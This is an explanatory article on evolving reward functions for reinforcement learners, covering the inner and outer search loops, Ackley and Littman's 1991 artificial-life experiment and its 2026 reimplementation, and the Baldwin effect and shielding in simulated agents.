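# Evolving reward functions for learning agents

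## What does it mean to evolve a reward function?

A reward function gives a learning agent a number at each step, and the agent learns to increase the total. Programmers usually write this function by hand. Evolving a reward function means finding it with a search that imitates natural selection. The search tries many candidate reward functions, trains a separate agent on each, and scores the agents by a different standard, called fitness. It then keeps and varies the reward functions whose agents scored best. Fitness may be a measure chosen by a designer, such as how fast a simulated robot runs, or survival and reproduction in a simulated world.

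Evolving a reward function is modeled on biology. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes two processes that shape an animal's brain. Evolution acts over generations and, among other things, sets the animal's internal reward, while learning acts within one lifetime and changes what the animal does to obtain that reward. Computer experiments have combined the two since 1991, when an artificial-life study used evolution to produce the network that evaluated each agent's situation.

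### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for learning to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, which summarizes everything in its surroundings and past that is relevant to what it should do next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which changes as it learns. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, meaning the sum averaged over chance outcomes.

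Reward often comes late. A corridor that leads to food pays nothing in itself, yet a hungry agent should walk down it. Many learners therefore keep a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a state or action. Q-learning, a standard method, stores one estimate Q for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

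Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the new state. The maximum is taken over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ at 0, the agent is "myopic" and pursues only the current step's reward.

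The learning process doesn't depend on where r comes from. The update runs the same way whether the reward is sensible or bad, so something outside the learner has to evaluate the choice of reward.

### Two loops

The search for a reward usually runs like this:

1. Create a set of candidate reward functions, at random or by varying a known one.
2. For each candidate, start a fresh learner with no experience and let it learn from that reward, which stays fixed, for a whole life or training run.
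3. Score that life by fitness, whatever amount of reward the learner collected.
4. Select the candidates whose learners scored highest and drop the rest.
5. Make new candidates from the survivors, by mutation (a small random change to one reward) or by recombination (joining parts of two).
6. Go back to step 2 with the new candidates, until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

Step 2 is the inner loop, in which an agent learns from a fixed reward function. The other steps make up the outer loop, which selects and varies the rewards. Recent engineering work keeps the two loops strictly separate. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards for simulated robots. It uses its measure of success, such as forward speed for a four-legged "ant", only to choose between rewards, and the learning algorithm in the inner loop never receives that measure.

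In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down what such a search is looking for:

r* = argmax over r ∈ R of E[ F(h) ], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A is the learner, including its algorithm and all its settings, and A(r) is that learner using the reward function r. P is a distribution over environments, and e is one environment drawn from it. In one of their simulations, two boxes of food stand in any two of a grid's four corners, so P covers six equally likely environments. The angle brackets stand for the learner's lifetime in e, and h is the resulting history of every observation and action. The fitness function F turns h into a single number. E[ ] averages that number over the draw of the environment and over chance within the lifetime. R is the set of reward functions the learner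 could use, argmax picks the one with the largest average, and r* is that function.

The exact average fitness is rarely available, so Singh and colleagues estimate it. They sample an environment, reset the learner's value estimates, run the learner for a lifetime and compute its fitness. They repeat this N times and take the mean.

The formula allows any method of searching R, not only evolution. In the simulation with the boxes, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards from a grid of values. The discount factor is part of the learner and not of F, so an agent that eats 50 meals has a fitness of 50, however little weight it gives to the later ones. R must include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent directly for what counts as fitness and for nothing else. If fitness is the number of children, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The search may select this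 reward or a quite different one.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) still seeks the reward function that maximises the fitness of the agent trained on it. This objective fits less well when several learners share an environment. Each learner's fitness then depends on what the others have learned, as Abrantes and colleagues point out, so the search has no fixed r* to approach.

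### A learner and a box

In a constructed example, a learner lives for 100 steps beside a box that starts closed. When the box is closed, the learner can open it or wait. When the box is open, the learner can eat, which brings a reward of 1, adds 1 to fitness and closes the box, or it can choose "open" again, which leaves the box open. Waiting brings a reward of 0. The learner has already learned the immediate reward of every action and looks no further ahead, so its discount factor is 0. The outer loop can change only the reward for opening.

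When that number is 0, the reward is the fitness-based reward. Opening a closed box and waiting then give the same reward, so the learner chooses between them at random and takes two steps on average to open the box. It eats on the next step. A hundred steps contain about 33 of these rounds, so fitness is about 33.

If opening the box gives a reward of 0.1 and eating gives 1, the learner opens a closed box at once, because 0.1 is more than 0, and eats from an open box at once, because 1 is more than 0.1. It eats 50 times. If opening gives 2 instead, the learner opens the box and then keeps reopening it for the rest of its life. It never eats, because eating gives only 1.

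Selection keeps the reward of 0.1, even though its learner collected 55 units of reward and the learner with the reward of 2 collected 200. Each candidate reward sets its own scale, so the totals that different learners collect don't show which reward is better. The outer loop therefore needs a separate score to compare them.

In the next round, a mutation might change 0.1 to 0.3. The score would stay at 50, as it does for every value between 0 and 1, so selection would not favor either value. The score collapses outside that range because at −0.1 the learner waits forever in front of the closed box, and at 1.1 it keeps reopening the box forever.

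The best reward also depends on the learner. One with a discount factor of 0.99 could learn that an open box leads to a meal, so it would open the box without any bonus, and opening rewards of 0 and 0.1 would both yield 50 meals. With a reward of 2, even this learner would keep reopening the box, because reopening yields 2 a step and alternating between opening and eating averages only 1.5. Singh and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their simulation, where some rewards kept both boxes open more often than the best reward did, at the expense of eating.

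### What passes to the next generation

In the procedure above, each new learner inherits only the reward function and learns its own policy and value function from scratch. Singh and colleagues divided the work this way because they expected the reward to capture what holds in every environment (food comes out of boxes) and the learned values to capture what holds in just one (where the boxes are).

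Some evolutionary methods pass on what a learner has acquired. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) discusses this for searches over a learner's settings, such as its learning rate. It calls a scheme Darwinian if the learner's parameters restart in each generation and Lamarckian if the offspring inherit them. The paper describes the Darwinian restart as inefficient because it loses knowledge that earlier generations gained. But the restart is useful for comparing rewards, because a fresh learner's score reflects the reward it learned from and is unaffected by its predecessors' training under other rewards.

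A search can also evolve policies directly, without rewards. The policy is typically a neural network, and the search adds random noise to its weights to create a batch of variants, runs each one, and shifts the weights towards the variants with the highest fitness. Each trial takes little computation because the policy doesn't have to learn during a run. But each trial yields only one number, and Abrantes and colleagues object that such searches discard most of the sequence of states and actions, which a reinforcement learner can use to work out which actions led to reward. If the box has moved, a learner that inherited a reward for opening boxes can also learn the new route, whereas an evolved policy, which is fixed, copes only if it happened to evolve some way of looking for the box.

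Gradient-based reward learning keeps both the reward and the learner, but replaces trial and error in the outer loop with calculus. Suppose the reward contains adjustable numbers, like the 0.1 for opening. A gradient method calculates how a small change in each number would affect the learner's policy and that policy's performance, then adjusts every number in the direction that improves performance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces this work from online gradient ascent on reward parameters in 2010 to methods that differentiate through the learning process itself. Differentiating through learning can take a lot of computation because it involves second derivatives of the learner's objective. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) eliminates these by using a closed formula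 for the learner's best policy.

Other reward-design methods change the reward while a single learner is still learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the learner starts by choosing all its actions equally often. The first reward update gives one very poor action the lowest possible reward and every other action the highest, and the learner stops choosing the poor action. The second update also penalises the next poor action, and the learner stops choosing that one too. The evolutionary procedure instead keeps each reward fixed for a learner's whole life and corrects it only in the next generation.

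Evolution needs no derivatives, so it works on rewards written as program code and with learners whose inner workings the search cannot access. The box shows another case where this matters. Fitness there is flat between 0 and 1 and drops to zero at the edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a fitness score measures only how good a reward is, not which way to change it, so the search has to try more rewards.

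The two approaches can overlap. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), the outer loop trains a model to propose rewards, using the resulting agents' performance on validation tasks as the model's own reward. The model improves by learning rather than by breeding a population of rewards, but an inner loop still tests each proposal by training an agent on it.

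### The price of a score

Each fitness score needs a whole training run, because a reward function's effect can't be measured until an agent has learned from it. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which evolves rewards for robots that move through crowds, contrasts this with other searches over program code, where a candidate such as a rule for planning delivery routes can be run and its result measured directly. In *EvoNav*'s full-scale runs, training an agent takes 10 million steps of simulated experience.

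Chang and colleagues report the time and expense of a modern search, which tested 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds, for a total of 80 training runs. On four high-end graphics cards, the whole search took 46 minutes for a simple flying robot and a little over 12 hours for a pair of robot hands that pour water from a kettle. The language model that wrote the candidate rewards cost less than one yuan (about 14 US cents) per task, and they estimate that training the agents typically costs several orders of magnitude more. Stopping earlier would have lowered the ant's score, which was 4.8 when the search ended after one round, 7.3 after five and 7.7 after seven.

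Tests that need little compute can replace some of the training. Zhao and colleagues first check whether a candidate reward ranks recorded robot journeys in a sensible order, which requires no training. They then train small stand-in policies for 8,000 steps, and only then run full training, for eight candidates over three rounds. In crowds whose members behave unpredictably, a hand-written reward brought the robot to its goal in 89.4% of attempts. Rewards from the first two stages reached 92.9%, and the full procedure reached 93.2%, so most of the gain in success came before any full-scale training. Full training did more for safety, cutting the share of attempts that ended in a collision from 5.9% to 4.5%.

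Evolving a reward function takes even more training because results depend partly on luck. Each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes its chance events, and a mediocre reward can win a round because of one lucky seed. Chang and colleagues therefore train on the winning reward again with five different seeds before they report its score.

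## What did the first experiment on evolved rewards show?

David Ackley and Michael Littman ran the experiment at Bellcore, the research laboratory of the regional US telephone companies, and published it in 1991 as *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. They wanted to know whether an agent can learn when birth and death are the only feedback it gets. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) traces the question to Ackley's interest in weak teachers. A strong teacher tells a learner the right answer, while a weaker one can only tell the learner whether a guess was right. Ackley was looking for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" possible, and decided that it was death.

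Although an individual can't learn from its own death, a population changes when some members die before reproducing. Ackley and Littman used births and deaths to select an inherited measure of how good a situation is. Each agent then learned from changes in that measure during its life.

### Two networks in one genome

Ackley and Littman called the algorithm evolutionary reinforcement learning, and Melanie Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) describes it in detail. Every agent has two small neural networks, and both receive a description of the agent's current situation. The evaluation network outputs a number that scores how good the situation is, and the action network outputs a code for the agent's next move. Learning changes the action network's inherited weights, but the evaluation network's weights stay fixed from birth to death.

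The genome is a string of 336 bits that encodes 84 weights at four bits each, so each weight can take one of 16 values. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) reconstructs the experiment and shows how these weights could be divided. Each agent has 28 inputs. Twenty-four measure how close the nearest object of each of six types is in each of four directions. The other four are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant. The evaluation network has one output and the action network has two, so 28 inputs require 84 weights, the number Mitchell gives. In this layout, the evaluation network's 28 weights, a third of the genome, define the reward.

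An agent can reproduce by copying its own genome or by combining it with that of a nearby agent, with occasional mutations. Offspring never inherit the weights that a parent learned, so the scheme is Darwinian. Evolution can improve the reward, the starting behaviour or both, whereas learners in the procedure of Singh and colleagues inherit only a reward.

In a separate experiment that didn't compare rewards, Ackley and Littman tested Lamarckian inheritance, in which individuals pass on improvements they have acquired. The experiment used about a million individuals, each a piece of code for solving a problem. According to Kelly, the Lamarckian populations found solutions almost twice as good as the Darwinian ones did.

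### One step of an agent's life

At each time step, the evaluation network scores the agent's new situation. The agent subtracts the previous step's score from the new one, and the difference is the reinforcement for its last action. Learning makes that action more likely in the situation where the agent took it if the score rose, and less likely if it fell. The agent then chooses its next move with the adjusted action network.

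This reward can weaken a good move, as an invented example shows. Suppose an evaluation network adds up its inputs, with a weight of 1 for plants, −2 for carnivores and 0 for everything else. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, the input for an object is 1 when the object is in the next cell, falls to 0.5 at a distance of four cells, and is 0 beyond that. A plant three cells to the east adds 0.67 to the score. When the agent steps east, the plant adds 0.83 instead, and the rise of about 0.17 strengthens the move. But if a carnivore comes into view four cells away during the same step, it takes 1 off the score, and learning weakens the move even though it brought the agent closer to food.

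A worse fault of this network is that it teaches the agent not to eat. When the agent eats a plant, the plant disappears, and the score drops by 1 if no other plant is in view. To avoid this, the evaluation network also needs a positive weight on energy, large enough for the gain in energy to outweigh the loss of the plant. This weight can evolve without a programmer setting it, because agents that lack it tend to starve.

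Because the reward is the change in score, an agent gains nothing by staying in a good place, such as beside a plant, as long as nothing else changes. The learner in the earlier box example, by contrast, could collect a reward of 2 at every step by reopening the same box.

### Learning from success and failure

The action network learns by complementary reinforcement back-propagation, which Ackley and Littman introduced in *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning* (1989). Back-propagation, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to a target. It needs a correct answer as the target, and an agent that learns from reward doesn't have one.

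The method builds the action network's training target from the agent's own action. Each of the network's two outputs is the probability that a random bit is 1, and the two bits select one of four directions. After a reward, the target is the bits the network just produced, which makes it more likely to produce them again. After a punishment, the target is the same bits with each one flipped.

Suppose the outputs are 0.3 and 0.6, and the random draw gives the bits 0 and 1. If the move improved the agent's situation, training pushes the first output towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the move made things worse, training pushes them towards 1 and 0 instead.

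The response to punishment is partly a guess. A bad result shows that one direction was wrong, but any of the other three might have been right, and the complement is only one of them. Ackley and Littman recognized that every choice of target after a failure involves an assumption, and they found it important to use a smaller learning rate for punishment than for reward.

They also repeated the adjustment, which improved performance significantly and added few weight updates. After a reward, the network keeps training until a new random draw produces the successful output again, and after a punishment, until a draw produces a different output. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stop after at most 20 repetitions.

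In their version, only the sign of the reinforcement affects learning, so a tiny improvement strengthens an action as much as a large one. An evolved evaluation network therefore has to get the direction of each change right, but not its size.

### The world

The agents live on a grid with plants, carnivores, trees and walls. An agent's only action is to move one cell in one of four directions. It eats by moving onto food, hides from carnivores in a tree and hurts itself by walking into a wall. It must keep its energy above a minimum, and it can reproduce once it has stored enough.

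In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's settings, the grid measures 100 by 100 cells. An agent can hold 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 per move, so with a full store it can make about 333 moves before it starves. Eating one plant refills the store. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50 of them in doing so. Each carnivore attack or collision with a wall removes a tenth of an agent's full health. Agents can see four cells away and carnivores six, so a carnivore can often start chasing an agent before the agent can see it.

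An agent's fitness in this world depends on how long it lives and how often it reproduces, and both depend on the other agents and the carnivores around it. The outer loop doesn't compute a fitness score, and it has no separate rounds because births and deaths happen all the time.

### What the comparison found

Ackley and Littman measured how long a population lasted before it died out. They compared populations with both learning and evolution to four others:

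- Agents with evolution alone inherited their action networks and never changed them.
- Agents with learning alone learned from their evaluation networks, but selection had no chance to improve either network over generations.
- Agents with fixed random weights neither learned nor evolved.
- Random walkers ignored their surroundings.

They ran each version 100 times, and stopped a run when all the agents were dead or a million steps had passed.

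Learning made the largest difference. Mitchell reports that learning alone did almost as well as learning and evolution together. Evolution alone was hardly better than fixed random weights, and both did considerably worse than random walking. About 60% of the populations with evolution alone were extinct by step 1,500.

Agents with eyes did worse than agents that wandered blindly, possibly because a bad fixed network keeps making the same mistake. If it sends an agent into a wall, the agent still faces the wall at the next step and the network is likely to send it the same way, whereas a random walker soon turns aside.

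Ackley and Littman suggested that learning helped so much more than evolution because "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function." In other words, a random genome is more likely to contain a useful goal than a useful way of reaching it. Once an agent has a useful goal, learning can work out the behaviour.

A rough count using the reconstructed networks makes this plausible. An evaluation network that favours nearby food needs positive weights on its four plant inputs, one for each direction. If each random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, one genome in 16 has this pattern. An action network that moves the agent towards food needs the right sign on eight weights, because each of the four plant inputs must push two output bits the correct way, and only one genome in 256 has that pattern. If the agent must also avoid carnivores, the odds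 become one in 256 for the evaluation network and one in 65,536 for the action network, so the gap between them grows from a factor of 16 to a factor of 256. The count leaves out the sizes of the weights and the need to value energy.

The comparison is weaker evidence that *evolving* the reward helped. Agents with learning alone had random evaluation networks, yet their populations lasted almost as long as those that combined learning with evolution. The small advantage of the combination could come from better rewards, better starting behaviour or both, since the genome contained both the evaluation network and the initial action weights. Separating these effects would have required a population that inherited its evaluation networks but started every newborn with random action weights, which none of Ackley and Littman's five versions included.

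### The 2026 reimplementation

For more than thirty years, other researchers had no complete specification for repeating the experiment. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the 1991 paper omits the learning rates and most other settings, and it includes no code or formal description of the networks' inputs. It also reports no confidence intervals or statistical tests for the comparison. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo wrote an open version, filled in the missing details themselves, and ran 4,000 trials of each strategy. Every strategy faced the same set of starting conditions, and each trial ended after 2,000 steps if the population was still alive.

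They also tested agents that use a list of two rules instead of a neural network. Each rule has a condition and a set of preferences among the four moves. The second rule has influence only to the extent that the first rule's condition fails. Conditions can be partly met, so an agent can adjust its rules gradually as it learns.

| Strategy | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000, out of 4,000 |
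|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural networks, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Neural networks, learning alone | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Neural networks, fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random walking | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Neural networks, evolution alone | 837 | 748 | 92 |
| Rule lists, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 1,123.5 | 902 |
| Rule lists, learning alone | 1,149 | 980 | 551 |
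| Rule lists, evolution alone | 1,013 | 891 | 254 |

The results for neural networks support the main findings from 1991. Learning and evolution together did best, and learning alone came fairly close. Adding learning to evolution improved the average by 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning improved it by only 61. Evolution alone again did worse than random walking. With 4,000 trials per strategy, these differences are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals of the five strategies in the top part of the table don't overlap.

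In 1991, fixed random weights did considerably worse than random walking, but in the new version they did better, by about 41 steps. The cause could be any of the settings that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose, such as the damage from hitting a wall. So the advantage of random walking over a fixed network seems to depend on the details of the simulated world, while the benefit of learning seems more robust.

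Agents that used rule lists with both learning and evolution lasted about 202 steps longer than agents that used neural networks with both. Rule lists with learning alone also outlasted neural networks with learning and evolution, by 74 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the form of the policy can matter more than adding evolution. They also replaced the evaluation network with a rule list, so the agents differed in their reward as well as their policy. But the rewards probably explain little of the gain, because rule lists had a 176-step advantage with evolution alone, when agents don't learn and so don't use a reward.

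### Why 2,000 steps are too few

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped their trials at 2,000 steps because of hardware limits. They counted populations still alive at that point as surviving 2,000 steps, so the averages understate how long the most successful strategies last. This affects rule lists with learning and evolution most, since nearly 23% of those populations reached the cap.

The cap is a bigger problem for the claims about evolution. The 1991 comparison allowed populations 500 times as long. Ackley and Littman also followed one exceptional population for millions of steps, and used it to argue that learned behaviour can gradually become inborn (the Baldwin effect) and that good inborn behaviour can protect bad reward genes from selection (which they called shielding). Both processes need many generations. Kelly reports that successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps,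 so one such life would last more than twelve times as long as a whole trial in the new version.

The 2,000-step cap cuts off the populations that matter most for these claims. The 479 neural-network populations still alive at that point might have gone on to improve their rewards or their inborn behaviour, whereas a population that dies out at step 800 has had little time to evolve. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave both long-run effects to future work. Their results therefore support the 1991 account of why learning helps early on, but neither confirm nor contradict its account of what happens later.

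### Ackley's hand-edited genomes

Ackley also tried to improve on the evolved agents. When he examined the genes of successful agents, he noticed some resources in the world that they weren't using. He edited their genomes so they would exploit these resources, then put the altered agents back in the world. Kelly writes that as individuals they scored higher than any agents before them.

Their populations, however, were always smaller than those that had evolved naturally. They never died out during Ackley's tests, but they were always close to it, and he doubted they could last more than 300 generations. "It's tough accepting that we can't figure out what's best in the long run," he told the artificial-life conference where he presented the work in 1990.

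Kelly treats this as the first testable proof that what is best for an individual may not be best for its species, but an anecdote is weak evidence for that claim. He doesn't report the population sizes, the number of runs, or whether Ackley changed the genes for evaluation, for action or for both. The cause is also unclear from his account. For example, the edited agents may have used up their food faster than it grew back, or coped badly when conditions changed.

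Still, the outcome makes sense in a world without an explicit fitness score. Ackley improved the agents using a measure of individual success, but the naturally evolved agents came from lineages that had survived many generations alongside relatives who ate the same plants.

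## When does evolution store knowledge in rewards, and when in behaviour?

An agent in Ackley and Littman's world can inherit knowledge about plants in two forms. Its evaluation network can give plants a positive weight, so that the agent learns to walk towards them, or its action network can start with weights that already make the agent do so. Whether evolution improves the evaluation network or the action network's starting weights depends mainly on how much fitness an agent loses by having to learn and how often the right behaviour changes.

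Research on this question builds on the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning on evolution when offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896.

### Two phases

*Development and the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2004) divides the Baldwin effect into two phases. In the first, learning guides selection. Individuals that start life close to a good behaviour can learn the rest, so they survive and leave more offspring, while others start too far away to learn it in a lifetime. In the second phase, also known as genetic assimilation, the learned behaviour becomes inborn. Mutation or recombination happens to produce an individual that behaves well from birth. This individual avoids the time and risk of learning, and its descendants gradually take over.

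In the Baldwin effect, unlike in Lamarckian inheritance, learning only changes which individuals reproduce, and the inborn version of the behaviour has to arise by chance.

*How learning can change the course of evolution* (Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing, 2019) cites broad definitions of the Baldwin effect, which cover any significant effect of learning on evolution, and a narrower one, in which genes evolve towards whatever individuals learn. For the narrower effect to occur, Downing says, the environment must stay nearly the same, learning must have some disadvantage, and genes must correspond closely to behaviour, so that a small genetic change can produce what learning produced.

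### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, measured the effect in a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if exactly the right connections are present. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: a 1 makes the connection present, a 0 makes it absent, and a question mark leaves it to learning.

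An organism in this model learns by picking random settings for its question marks on each of the 1,000 trials in its life. If it finds the right pattern, it keeps those settings, but its offspring inherit the question marks.

Without question marks, evolution has to find one pattern among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. An organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour any organism until one has all 20. Even that organism would have trouble passing on its advantage, because mating with a partner that has different genes would probably break up the combination.

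Downing gives the fitness formula as follows, where g is the number of guesses the organism needed:

fitness = 20 − 19 × g / 1,000 if the organism finds the pattern, and 0 if it doesn't

An organism with even one wrong fixed gene (a 1 or 0) can never succeed, so the table applies the formula only to organisms whose fixed genes are all correct.

| Genes left to learning | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
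|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20.0 |

Learning turns the spike in fitness into a slope. Replacing a question mark with the correct fixed gene halves the number of settings to search, so selection can favour a partial solution. An organism with ten question marks has an average fitness of 7.5, and a mutation that fixes one of them correctly raises the average to 11.5.

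The slope also makes it much easier to get started. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the original simulation, half the starting genes were question marks, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. The chance that an organism has no wrong genes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so a population of 1,000 has about three such organisms. Most of these have too many question marks to find the pattern within their lifetimes, but there is still a 43% chance that at least one organism in the first generation finds it. If the population had only random 1s and 0s, the chance would be about 0.1%.

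In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, evolution without learning never solved the problem. With learning, average fitness rose, and Mitchell and Forrest (1993) report in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that some organisms evolved with all their connections correctly fixed. But selection for the last few genes was very weak. Replacing the final question mark with the correct gene saves one guess on average and raises fitness by only 0.1%.

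Later researchers questioned how general the result is. Fernando and colleagues describe a study by Santos and others in which half the starting genes were correct and half were wrong. Evolution alone needed no more generations, on average, than evolution with learning. With the original mix of genes, evolution with learning was significantly faster. Hinton and Nowlan said that the Baldwin effect matters only for problems that are hard for evolution to search without learning.

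Hinton and Nowlan also assume that an organism can recognize the right pattern when it finds it. Otherwise it would keep guessing and lose the pattern again. They point out that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, and suggest that some traits that are now inborn may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors learned to reach. In reinforcement learning terms, recognizing the pattern is a reward function that returns 1 for the right pattern and 0 for any other. Hinton and Nowlan built this function into their model, whereas in Ackley and Littman's world the reward function had to evolve.

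### From liking plants to approaching them

Ackley and Littman looked for the two phases in the exceptional population that lived for millions of steps. To do this, they had to work out which genes were under selection at different times.

They used the amount of variation in each gene as a clue to how much it mattered for survival. Mutations occur in every gene, but those that make their carriers likely to starve tend to die out, so a gene where most changes are harmful stays nearly the same across the population. Where mutations make no difference, they build up, and agents come to carry many versions of the gene.

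According to Mitchell and Forrest, Ackley and Littman compared the genes for evaluating nearby food with the genes for the initial response to it. In the early generations, the evaluation genes stayed fairly constant while the response genes varied more. Later in the run, this pattern reversed.

Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach plants, and they could do so only if they inherited an evaluation network that rated being near plants highly. Agents that learned survived long enough for mutations to produce newborns that approached plants without having to learn. Once most agents did this from birth, the inherited evaluation of plants made much less difference to how much they ate, so selection on the evaluation genes weakened.

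Selection acted on evaluation first, plausibly because useful goals appear in random genomes more often than useful behaviour does. Learning could then supply the behaviour until a suitable set of action genes appeared.

However, the evidence for this account is thin. Mitchell and Forrest wrote in 1993 that the effect had not been completely analysed and that its strength was unknown. Variation is also an indirect measure of selection. A gene can be uniform because the population descends from one recent ancestor, even if the gene does nothing useful. Many long runs would help rule this out, since chance would favour different genes in different runs. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo have published code that could produce such runs if someone removed the 2,000-step cap.

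### How good behaviour shields a bad reward

Weaker selection on evaluation genes does more than let them vary harmlessly. Through shielding, harmful versions can survive as well.

Suppose an agent's inborn weights make it run from any carnivore it sees. A mutation then changes its evaluation of carnivores from bad to good. Each successful escape now lowers the agent's score, so learning weakens its tendency to run. But an agent that runs well spends little time near carnivores, so this learning happens rarely, and the agent may reproduce before its tendency to run has weakened much.

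An agent's offspring inherit its bad evaluation gene along with the action weights it was born with. Each newborn therefore starts out running from carnivores, as its parent did, and the bad gene can spread through the population by chance.

A decayed evaluation network becomes dangerous when the inborn behaviour stops working. If a mutation damages the tendency to run from carnivores, or the carnivores start to hunt differently, the decayed network trains the agent to approach them, where a good one would have trained it to escape. A population can therefore look well adapted long after it has lost the ability to correct such failures by learning.

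In the long-lived population, the evaluation genes decayed in this way before the population died out. The order of events fits Ackley and Littman's account, but a single extinction isn't enough to show that the decay caused it. Food, carnivores or chance could also have ended the run.

Shielding also matters to engineers who evolve rewards. If the genome includes a starting policy as well as a reward, an agent can score well despite a poor reward. Singh and colleagues avoid this by having their learners inherit only the reward.

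### When the right behaviour changes

An inherited reward should be most valuable when the right behaviour keeps changing but the things worth having stay the same. Littman and Ackley studied such worlds in a companion paper, *Adaptation in Constant Utility Non-Stationary Environments* (1991). In these environments, an action's results change over time, but the value of each result stays constant. Their simulations showed that a population that both learns and evolves can tolerate much faster change than one that only evolves.

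In a hypothetical example, an agent lives for 100 steps and pulls one of two levers at each step. One lever always gives a meal and the other gives nothing. The agent can inherit a preference for one lever, a reward for food, or both. The reward lets it learn, so if its first pull brings nothing, it switches levers for the rest of its life.

An agent with both a food reward and a preferred lever gets 100 meals if that lever is the right one and 99 if it is wrong. Without the food reward, the agent never switches, so it gets either 100 meals or none. With the food reward but no preference, it chooses its first lever at random and averages 99.5 meals. The next table shows how much an agent loses if it lacks either one.

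| Generations in which the preferred lever is wrong | Average meals lost without the food reward | Average meals lost without the lever preference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 0 |

If the levers never change, losing the food reward does no harm. Selection keeps the inborn preference, but mutations can destroy the reward, as in shielding. If the preference is wrong in more than one generation in 200, the reward is worth more than the preference. These averages understate the reward's value, because an agent that gets no meals leaves no offspring.

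The balance also depends on how quickly the agent learns. If it needs 20 failed pulls before it switches, the two parts become equally valuable only when the preference is wrong in 10% of generations. Slow learning therefore favours inborn behaviour, even in a world that changes fairly often.

An inherited reward can also fail, because the value of things can change. If the food became deadly, the same reward would still teach the agent to find the lever that delivers it.

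Evolution can also store knowledge by giving agents a good starting point for learning. Aguilar and colleagues simulated agents that forage for two kinds of food, with a different kind more plentiful in each season. Each agent inherits an aptitude, which sets its initial skill. Getting better with one food makes it worse with the other. Skill in the middle of the range is inefficient. For example, when the chance of success is the square of skill, an agent halfway along succeeds only 25% of the time with either food.

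When the seasons changed quickly, populations of learning agents evolved a middling aptitude, even though no agent learned to be a generalist during its life. An agent that started in the middle could quickly specialize in whichever food was plentiful. Populations without learning evolved a different aptitude. The genes had therefore moved away from the behaviour that agents learned, contrary to the narrower definition of the Baldwin effect. The reward for successful foraging was fixed by design, so the result concerns inherited skill.

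### When learning hides genetic differences

Learning can also slow evolution down. Two agents may inherit very different action weights, yet reach the same behaviour after a little learning and leave the same number of offspring. Selection then cannot favour the better weights. Giles Mayley, who studied this in simulations in the 1990s, called it the hiding effect.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning has both helpful and harmful effects. An organism with ten question marks gains a great deal from one more correct gene because it often runs out of guesses, while an organism with only one question mark gains almost nothing because guessing already solves the problem. Mitchell and Forrest conclude more generally that if a trait is too easy to learn, there is little pressure for it to become inborn.

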